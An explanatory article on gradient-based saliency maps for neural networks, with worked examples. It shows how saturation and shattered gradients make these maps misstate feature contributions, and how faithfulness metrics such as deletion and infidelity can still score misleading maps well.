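# Why faithfulness metrics can give good scores to misleading gradient saliency maps, and what testing on complex networks shows

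## What does a saliency map claim, and how is the claim scored?

A saliency map is a list of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a neural network. An image classifier's map has a score for every pixel, usually shown as a heatmap over the image, and a text network's map has a score for every word. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe some of the uses: a developer wants to know which spurious feature caused an error, a clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and lenders in the United States must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit.

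The saliency maps that take the least computation use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each input feature changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all features. Nobody has an independent record of what a large network relied on, so researchers check maps with numerical tests called faithfulness metrics. These tests have weaknesses, and a misleading gradient map can still score well.

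### One number per feature

We treat the network as a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features, and returns a single score $f(x)$. A classifier has one score for each class, and a map explains one class at a time. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw value that the network converts into a probability.

An attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one number per feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define $\phi_i$ as the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction relative to a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of features. They use a baseline because people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Every pixel in a network's input must have some value, so the analyst has to choose values that represent absence.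 Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the population average, a draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. The choice can change the map, which is one reason they hold that every attribution method makes assumptions.

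### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model behaves on the given input, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two, and adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

Suppose a classifier has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. A faithful map highlights the grass. Anyone who grades the map by its overlap with a hand-drawn box around the cow will mark it wrong, and for this reason Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that human annotation cannot test whether a map is correct. Looking harder at the heatmap does not help much either. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out, a viewer who sees an unexpected map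 cannot tell whether the network has learned something odd or the explanation is faulty. (Whether the reasoning that a language model writes out is faithful to its computation is a different matter.)

### Four maps from one gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any particular image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives. This gives the plain gradient map:

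$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues discarded the signs of the derivatives and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel. Many later users keep the signs, because a negative derivative marks a feature whose increase lowers the score.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

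$$\phi_i^{\text{g}\times\text{i}} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The estimate is good only if the slope at $x$ stays the same all the way to zero, which it doesn't in a network whose output has levelled off.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input in place of the slope at the input alone:

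$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i^{\text{IG}} = f(x) - f(x')$$

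Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 at a baseline of zero to 1 at the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which features can switch from baseline to input value, credits each feature with one half. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective.

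The last of the four, SmoothGrad, is an average of plain gradients over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed it because the gradient of a real network can jump between images that look the same to a person:

$$\phi_i^{\text{SG}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

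They judged the results by eye. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps on a large image network, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are slopes, in units of output per unit of input. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are contributions, in units of output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, uses these units to distinguish "sensitivity" from "attribution". Its example is the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at $X_1 = X_2 = 0$, where the slope is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine term.

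*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar earns more in the second, where the slope is nearly ten times as steep. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The rankings by slope and by contribution are both correct, but a reader who takes the slope for the contribution gets the order backwards.

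### How the metrics work

A faithfulness metric takes a model, an input and a map and returns a number. Many such metrics exist. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. Metrics for attributions usually perturb the input, measure the change in the output, and compare that change with the map.

Let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input with the features in a set $S$ removed, and let $x_S$ be the input with only those features kept. Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores in the map.

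**Deletion and insertion.** The deletion test removes features from the top of the ranking downwards and tracks the score. If the ranking is right, the score should collapse early. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the same idea as an average over $L$ steps:

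$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{S_k})$$

Lower is better for deletion. Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds the top features first, so there higher is better.

"Removing" a pixel means overwriting it, and how this is done matters. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started with a blurred image, because the classifier might classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Gevaert and colleagues stopped deleting after 15 percent of the pixels, since a heavily masked picture no longer resembles anything in the training data.

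**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** These are the text versions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, start from a rationale $R$, a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction. With $f$ as the probability of the predicted class,

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

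A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the predicted probability drops a lot when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning it drops little when only the rationale is kept. To score a saliency map, DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a rationale by taking the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the average length of the human-marked rationales in that dataset. Alternatively, they average the scores obtained with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

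Their results also show that the most plausible scores can have the lowest measured faithfulness. On film reviews, they compared three sets of scores for the same network: its attention weights (internal weights with which it combines the words), gradients, and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the text. Agreement with human-marked words was 0.417 for attention, 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME. The order was reversed for comprehensiveness, at 0.129, 0.142 and 0.187. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, however, LIME scored highest on both measures.

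**Correlation with the effect of removal.** The tests so far depend on which features come first and ignore the actual numbers. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test, Sensitivity-n, that uses the numbers. It draws random sets of $n$ features, adds up the scores of each set, and correlates the sums with the fall in output when those features go to zero:

$$\text{Corr}_{|S| = n} \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i, \; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \Big)$$

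They sampled one hundred sets for each value of $n$. A correlation of 1 means that the sums track the falls perfectly.

**Infidelity.** Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalised the correlation test in two ways. They allowed any random perturbation $I$ of the input, and they replaced the correlation with a mean squared error:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I} \Big[ \big( I^\top \phi - \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \big)^2 \Big]$$

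The term $I^\top \phi$ is the map's predicted change, and the rest of the bracket is the actual change. A lower score is better. The perturbation may reset every feature, a random subset of features, or a square patch of an image to the baseline, and it may include noise.

The formula multiplies the map by the perturbation, so it treats the map's values as slopes. Gradient times input gives contributions, which have the wrong units, so an analyst must rescale the map or the formula before scoring it this way. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing slopes with contributions.

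### A model with nothing to hide

A linear model with three features makes it possible to check all this by hand. Let

$$f(x) = 5x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3, \qquad x = (1, 4, 3), \qquad x' = (0, 0, 0)$$

The score is $5 + 8 - 3 = 10$ at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Feature | Value | Plain gradient (the weight) | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Fall in score when the feature goes to zero |
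|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The last three columns agree because the function is linear. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the average slope between the baseline and the input equals the slope at the input, and Integrated Gradients reduces to $w_i x_i$. Setting a feature to zero also removes exactly $w_i x_i$ from the sum. The features do not interact, so these drops add up when several features are removed. Removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 5 + 8 = 13.

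On a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the measured effect of removal all give the same map, so no metric based on removal can distinguish them. The correlation is 1 for all three. The top score for gradient times input is correct here, but it doesn't indicate how well the method would do on a nonlinear model.

Ancona and colleagues proved that linearity is also necessary. The contribution methods they studied, including these, match the effect of removing every possible subset only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Trained networks can behave linearly. When they tested a very shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods coincided and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every subset size.

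The agreement also depends on the zero baseline. With $x' = (0, 4, 0)$, Integrated Gradients would give feature 2 a score of zero, because the input and the baseline no longer differ there, while gradient times input would still give it 8. Gradient times input always gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network has correctly recognised the ball.

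The plain gradient differs from the other methods in the table. It ranks feature 1 first, although feature 2 has the largest effect. SmoothGrad gives the same numbers as the gradient, since noise does not alter a constant slope. Deleting features in the gradient's order takes the score from 10 to 5, then −3, then 0, an average of 0.67. Deleting them in the order of their contributions takes it to 2, then −3, then 0, a better (lower) average of −0.33. The contributions also score higher on the correlation test, at 1 compared with 0.70 for the gradient.

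Infidelity gives the opposite result. Suppose each perturbation sets one feature to zero. The plain gradient correctly predicts that the output will fall by $5 \times 1$, $2 \times 4$ and $-1 \times 3$, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient times input, without rescaling, predicts a fall of $8 \times 4 = 32$ for feature 2 when the true fall is 8, and its infidelity averaged over the three perturbations is 204. Gevaert and colleagues multiply each map by a best-fitting constant before they compute infidelity, to make different methods comparable. That would reduce the infidelity here to about 4.7. It would reach zero only if each score were divided by the value of its own feature.

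### When a metric counts as fooled

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there is a pair of explanations that the metrics rank in opposite order. They show that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent. The linear model shows the same for deletion and infidelity, though neither metric is in error. Deletion scores the map as a ranking by contribution, while infidelity scores it as a set of slopes. In this model, the plain gradient gives the slopes exactly but ranks the contributions incorrectly.

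Disagreement between metrics therefore does not, on its own, show that one of them has failed. Showing that requires a fixed definition of the model's reliance on a feature and a case in which that reliance is clear. For a saliency map, the natural definition is the effect of the feature's presence on the output, compared with a stated baseline. For some functions, such as the minimum of two numbers, reasonable people will divide the credit differently, so no single map is correct. But the facts are often clear enough to judge a map. For example, a feature that changed the output a great deal should not rank below one that the model ignores.

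A metric is fooled when it ranks a map that misstates the model's reliance above a map that states it correctly. If $M$ is a metric for which higher is better, this means

$$M(\phi^{\text{wrong}}) > M(\phi^{\text{right}})$$

for the same model and the same input. The word implies no intent on the part of the network, the method or the person who drew the map.

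## When does the gradient misstate what a network relies on?

In the linear model, the gradient gave every slope exactly, and multiplying the slopes by the inputs gave the right contributions. This can fail in a trained network for two reasons. The network's output can level off, so the slope at the input is close to zero even for a feature that contributed most to the output. The slope can also jump between inputs that look identical, so its value at any one point is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

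### An output that has levelled off

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the first problem, saturation, with a function of a single feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}, \qquad x = 1, \qquad x' = 0$$

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to $1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$ at the input. There is only one feature, so it accounts for the whole rise and nobody can dispute how to divide the credit. The slope is $5e^{-5x}$, which shrinks quickly as the output nears its ceiling:

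| $x$ | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

At the input the gradient is 0.034. Gradient times input is also 0.034, because $x = 1$. As an estimate of what happens when the feature goes to zero, that number is too small by a factor of 29. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole stretch from 0 to 1, including the steep part near the baseline, and gets the right answer:

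$$\phi^{\text{IG}} = (1 - 0) \int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha} \, d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$$

The error is more serious when there is a second feature to compare. If we add a term $0.1\,x_2$ to the function, with $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the second feature contributes 0.1, about a tenth as much as the first. But its slope is also 0.1, three times the slope of the first feature, so the gradient and gradient times input both wrongly rank the second feature above the first.

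Most image networks are built from a simpler part, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. Even one such unit can make the gradient vanish. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say this violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Any method with the completeness property satisfies the axiom, because that one feature then has to account for the whole difference in output.

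### Saturation in image networks

Ordinary image classifiers saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied Inception, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs. They took 30 random photographs and brightened each one from black, multiplying its pixel values by a factor $\alpha$ that rose from 0 to 1, and tracked the probability of the class the network chose at full brightness. The probability flattened for all 30 photographs, and for most of them it was already flat at $\alpha = 0.2$.

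The logits and the activity of the intermediate layers also flattened, so the softmax alone does not explain the effect. The softmax is the last step of the network, and it could flatten the output because it turns logits into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

One photograph shows this effect on a saliency map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether those areas mattered to the network in a way that people cannot see, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked them out. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. In the darkened copies of the photograph, at low $\alpha$, the gradients were largest on the camera itself. This is a single image, and black patches can have effects of their own, but if the network had relied on the missing pixels, the probability would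 probably have fallen.

They found more saturation than they had reason to expect. Saturated units hinder training, so an accurate network should have few of them. They hypothesize that saturation develops late in training. While the network is still learning a feature, the gradient for that feature is large. Once the network has learned it well, typical inputs lie far from the decision boundary and the gradient shrinks. If that is right, the gradient is least informative about the features the network has learned best.

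In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) made a similar measurement on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, starting from a grey image instead of a black one. On average, the logit had covered 90 percent of its rise by $\alpha = 0.28$ for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19. Saturation is therefore common, but how early it occurs depends a good deal on the network.

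With one feature, a flat output means a gradient of zero. With many features it doesn't. Along the line from the baseline to the image, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) = \sum_{i} (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this sum has 150,528 terms, and it can be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel. Miglani and colleagues found such cancellation where the logit barely changed but the magnitude of its gradient stayed well above zero. A saturated image network's heatmap can therefore still be bright in places that contributed little to the score.

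The map also depends on which output we differentiate. The derivative of a probability $p$ includes the gradient of its logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.006 for the camera photograph. This multiplier shrinks every pixel's score by the same factor, so on its own it makes the map fainter without changing the ranking.

### Gradients that resemble noise

The second problem does not require the output to level off. Take the function

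$$g(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

which never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line $g(x) = x$. A feature that goes from 0 to 1 contributes about 1. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and goes through a full cycle whenever $x$ changes by about 0.006. Depending on where exactly the input happens to lie, the gradient can make the feature look eleven times as important as it is, or strongly harmful.

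Smilkov and colleagues saw something like this in Inception. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values while gradually adding a very small amount of random noise to the photograph. A person could not have told the first image from the last, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the three derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

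Jumps in the gradient are expected in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border, where some unit switches on or off. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed how depth affects the gradients of an untrained network. They first computed the gradient of a toy network at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The network had a single number as input and output, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient was what they call shattered: it resembled white noise, in which you can't predict one value from the previous one.

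Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by writing the gradient as a sum over the paths from a neuron to the output. Each path whose units are all switched on contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, the terms for different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they switch on the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both of two typical inputs. Half the units switched on by one input are then also switched on by the other, so each further layer halves the share of common paths. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$.

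Residual networks add skip connections, which copy the input of a layer and add it to the layer's output. The copy is a route that is open for every input. In each layer the variance of the gradient now doubles, while the covariance grows by a factor of only 3/2, so the correlation shrinks by a factor of 3/4. It falls much more slowly if the network also uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activity of each unit to a standard mean and spread:

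| Network | Correlation after $L$ layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.056 | practically 0 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Scaling down the part of each layer that the skip connection bypasses helps further. With a factor of 0.1, the predicted correlation at 100 layers is 0.7. In tests of convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the structure in the gradients vanished with depth in the plain networks but survived in the residual ones, as the theory predicts.

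All of this concerns networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but they leave open how shattering and learning interact. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, and their theorems compare typical pairs of inputs, which may be quite different images. Sarpong and Commey describe shattering as a known property of deep networks that grows with depth, but the 2017 analysis does not establish this for trained networks.

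### Is the noise an error?

The pixels scattered across a noisy saliency map might be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful, or the fluctuations in the gradient might be meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues did not claim to know which, but they built SmoothGrad on the second guess.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue for the first, that the grain in the map comes from the network itself. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that change slowly across the picture to high frequencies that change from pixel to pixel. A function can be broken down in the same way, and a sharp corner like the one in a ReLU requires many high frequencies. They argue mathematically that for data such as images, where neighbouring values are strongly correlated, high frequencies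 in the network's function accompany high frequencies in its gradient map.

To measure the grain they define the expected frequency of a map $e_f(x)$. It is the average frequency in the map, weighted by the power $S(\omega)$ at each frequency $\omega$:

$$\text{EF}\big(e_f(x)\big) = \int \omega \, S_{e_f(x)}(\omega) \, d\omega$$

A map of smooth blobs has a low expected frequency and a speckled map has a high one.

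If sharp corners cause the grain, rounding them off should reduce it. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve, the softplus $\frac{1}{\beta} \ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which bends gently for small $\beta$ and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They trained convolutional networks on several image datasets, changing only $\beta$, and stopped training at a fixed accuracy for each dataset to make the comparison fair. The expected frequency of the gradient map rose with $\beta$ throughout. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a smooth one with $\beta = 0.9$ (in units of $10^{-4}$). Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286. When training continued past the fixed accuracy, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy on held-out images.

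The second measure, the explanation gap, is about what smoothing does to a map. The average of a network's gradients over noisy inputs is the exact gradient of another function, namely the network's output averaged over the same noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains a blurred surrogate $\tilde{f}$ in place of $f$. The gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

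$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\| \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \big\|^2 \, dx$$

The surrogate usually can't be obtained, so the change in expected frequency serves as a stand-in. For SmoothGrad, this change was 0.104 on the ReLU network and 0.005 on the smooth network.

This is a serious objection to treating the grain as "noise" and removing it. If a network does respond to fine detail, the speckled map is accurate and the clean one describes a different network from the one in use. The clean map would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a classifier is brittle. The smooth networks' loss of accuracy also fits the idea that ReLU networks use some of the fine detail.

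However, these measures can't establish whether the gradient misstates what a network relies on. The plain gradient has an explanation gap of zero by definition, because it involves no surrogate, even for the exponential function above, where it misses 97 percent of the contribution. The stand-in, expected frequency, also stays the same when a map is shifted sideways. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a map that highlights the wrong corner of the picture is a different explanation. Their theorem links the total amount of fine detail in the network to the amount in the map, which doesn't show that any particular bright pixel mattered.

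The rippled line $g$ shows how both sides can be right. Its gradient of −9 or 11 is correct for a change of a thousandth or less, so it is useful for finding tiny changes that flip a decision. But it is a poor explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0, because the ripple contributes at most 0.01. We can test whether a real network resembles the rippled line or actually relies on its fine detail by removing the detail and measuring the output. In the test on the camera photograph, this did not lower the score much.

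The ReLU explanation also has limits. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the version with ReLUs had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than one with a smoother activation (0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Depth had little effect on the frequencies, which seems at odds with shattering. But the frequency study measured the grain within a single map, while the shattering study measured the correlation between gradients at different inputs. The main frequency experiments also used trained networks of only three to five layers.

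Other work has smoothed the network or its backward pass to improve faithfulness scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, replaced ReLUs with softplus units, and pooling steps that keep only the largest value with a smooth equivalent. The resulting explanations had better infidelity scores. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, smooth only the backward pass. A ReLU normally either passes the signal back or blocks it, so a tiny change in the input can add or remove a whole part of the map. They replace this on-off switch with something closer to the probability that the unit would be on for similar inputs. This improved the results in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and five metrics of faithfulness, stability and localisation, which is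 encouraging to the extent that the metrics are reliable.

### What averaging repairs

SmoothGrad helps with jumpy gradients but does very little for saturation, because it averages gradients only close to the input. Integrated Gradients averages them all the way to the baseline, so it includes the region where the output rises. On the rippled line, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 is enough for SmoothGrad to recover a slope of 1.00. On the exponential function, where the feature contributed 0.993, noise of 0.1 raises SmoothGrad's score only from 0.034 to 0.038, and noise of 0.2 raises it to 0.056.

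Integrated Gradients is the better tool for saturation, but in a deep network it doesn't entirely remove the problem. Miglani and colleagues split the integral at the point where the logit had covered 90 percent of its rise. The flat stretch beyond that point accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but on Inception-v3 its part of the map was about 2.5 times as large in total magnitude as the part from the rising stretch. The positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so completeness still holds, but they remain visible in the heatmap. Dropping the flat stretch gave less noisy maps and did better on a test that compares removing the top-ranked pixels with removing the bottom-ranked ones (0.284 for the rising stretch, 0.249 for the full integral and 0.157 for the flat stretch, where higher is better). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise locates the informative gradients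 where the logit changes fastest.

A feature's score can depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the exponential function's feature gets a score of 0.075 instead of 0.993. Both are right, since little of the rise happens after 0.5. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, using a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer so that the network's predictions stayed exactly the same. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline gave a different map for the shifted version. With a black image as the baseline, the maps agreed. But when the researchers instead shifted the inputs by a picture of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the map even with the black baseline.

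It's debatable how damaging this is. After the first shift, zero stands for white instead of black, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a map should change with the baseline, and they blame researchers who don't report which one they used. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also treats an explicit baseline as an advantage, because it makes the question clear. But it warns that some baselines, such as an average climate state, may never occur in reality, and that even a line between two realistic states may pass through impossible ones. The gradients at those points come from inputs the model wasn't trained on.

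Attributions computed along a path from the baseline to the input depend on which path is used. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$. The straight line gives each feature one half. A path that raises $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ nothing, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ moves, and gives $x_2$ the full 1. In both cases the scores sum to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it derives uniqueness from several different sets of axioms, which leaves the user to choose among them.

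Researchers have not agreed on an answer. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists variants of integrated gradients that blur the image step by step, follow a path through points with low gradients, or average over baselines drawn from the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds one that introduces the image's coarse structure before its fine detail, on the grounds that a straight-line path introduces signal and noise at the same rate.

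SmoothGrad needs enough noise to average out the jumps in the gradient, but more noise makes the map less specific to the input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise also pushes some pixel values outside their valid range, and that these samples add further noise. SmoothGrad also doesn't correct faults in the method it is applied to. When Kindermans and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients with the all-zeros baseline, the maps for the original and shifted digits still differed.

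### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to catch misleading maps, used a test that doesn't measure faithfulness. It replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. A map that stayed the same could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. The plain gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value, but when signs were kept, the correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost at once.

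The check was influential, and some people began using it to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why that is a mistake. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, a faithful map should show that part as irrelevant both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text.

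Binder and colleagues also found that the noise in shattered gradients helps a method pass the randomisation check. Methods score better on this check when their maps differ more before and after randomisation, and two maps of unrelated noise differ about as much as maps can. When the researchers covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all of which had beaten it on the randomisation check.

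## How can a metric agree with a misleading gradient map?

The randomisation check only tests whether a map depends on the trained weights. Infidelity is a more direct test because it compares the output changes a map predicts with the changes that occur. But it can still give a nearly perfect score to a gradient that badly misstates a feature's contribution. If the analyst tests the gradient with tiny changes to the input, the map's predictions will match the measured changes even on a saturated function, because neither the map nor the test involves removing a feature.

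### The best possible map depends on the perturbation

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted change in output, $I^\top \phi$, and the actual change, $f(x) - f(x - I)$. This is the error of a linear regression in which the perturbations $I$ are the data, the actual changes are the values to predict, and the numbers in the map $\phi$ are the coefficients. So for any choice of perturbations, some map has the lowest infidelity.

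Yeh and colleagues derived that map:

$$\phi^* = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[ I I^\top \big] \Big)^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}\big[ I I^\top g(x, I) \big], \qquad g(x, I) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big( x - (1-t) I \big) \, dt$$

The term $g(x, I)$ is the average gradient along the straight line from the perturbed input to the original. Multiplying it by the change in each feature gives Integrated Gradients. The best map is therefore a weighted average of these average gradients, with each perturbation weighted most along the direction it moves the input.

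Suppose each perturbation changes a single feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Every score then has its own test, and the error is zero if

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x - \varepsilon e_i)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for the rest. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side becomes the partial derivative. In that limit the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity of any map. This holds for every network that is smooth at $x$, however little the slope there has to do with the features' contributions.

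Other perturbations give the best score to other maps. If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the input, is the occlusion map, which lists how much the output falls when each feature is removed alone. If the perturbations remove random subsets of features with particular weights, the best map gives the Shapley values. If the only perturbation resets every feature to the baseline at once, the map has to satisfy only one equation, and every map with the completeness property does.

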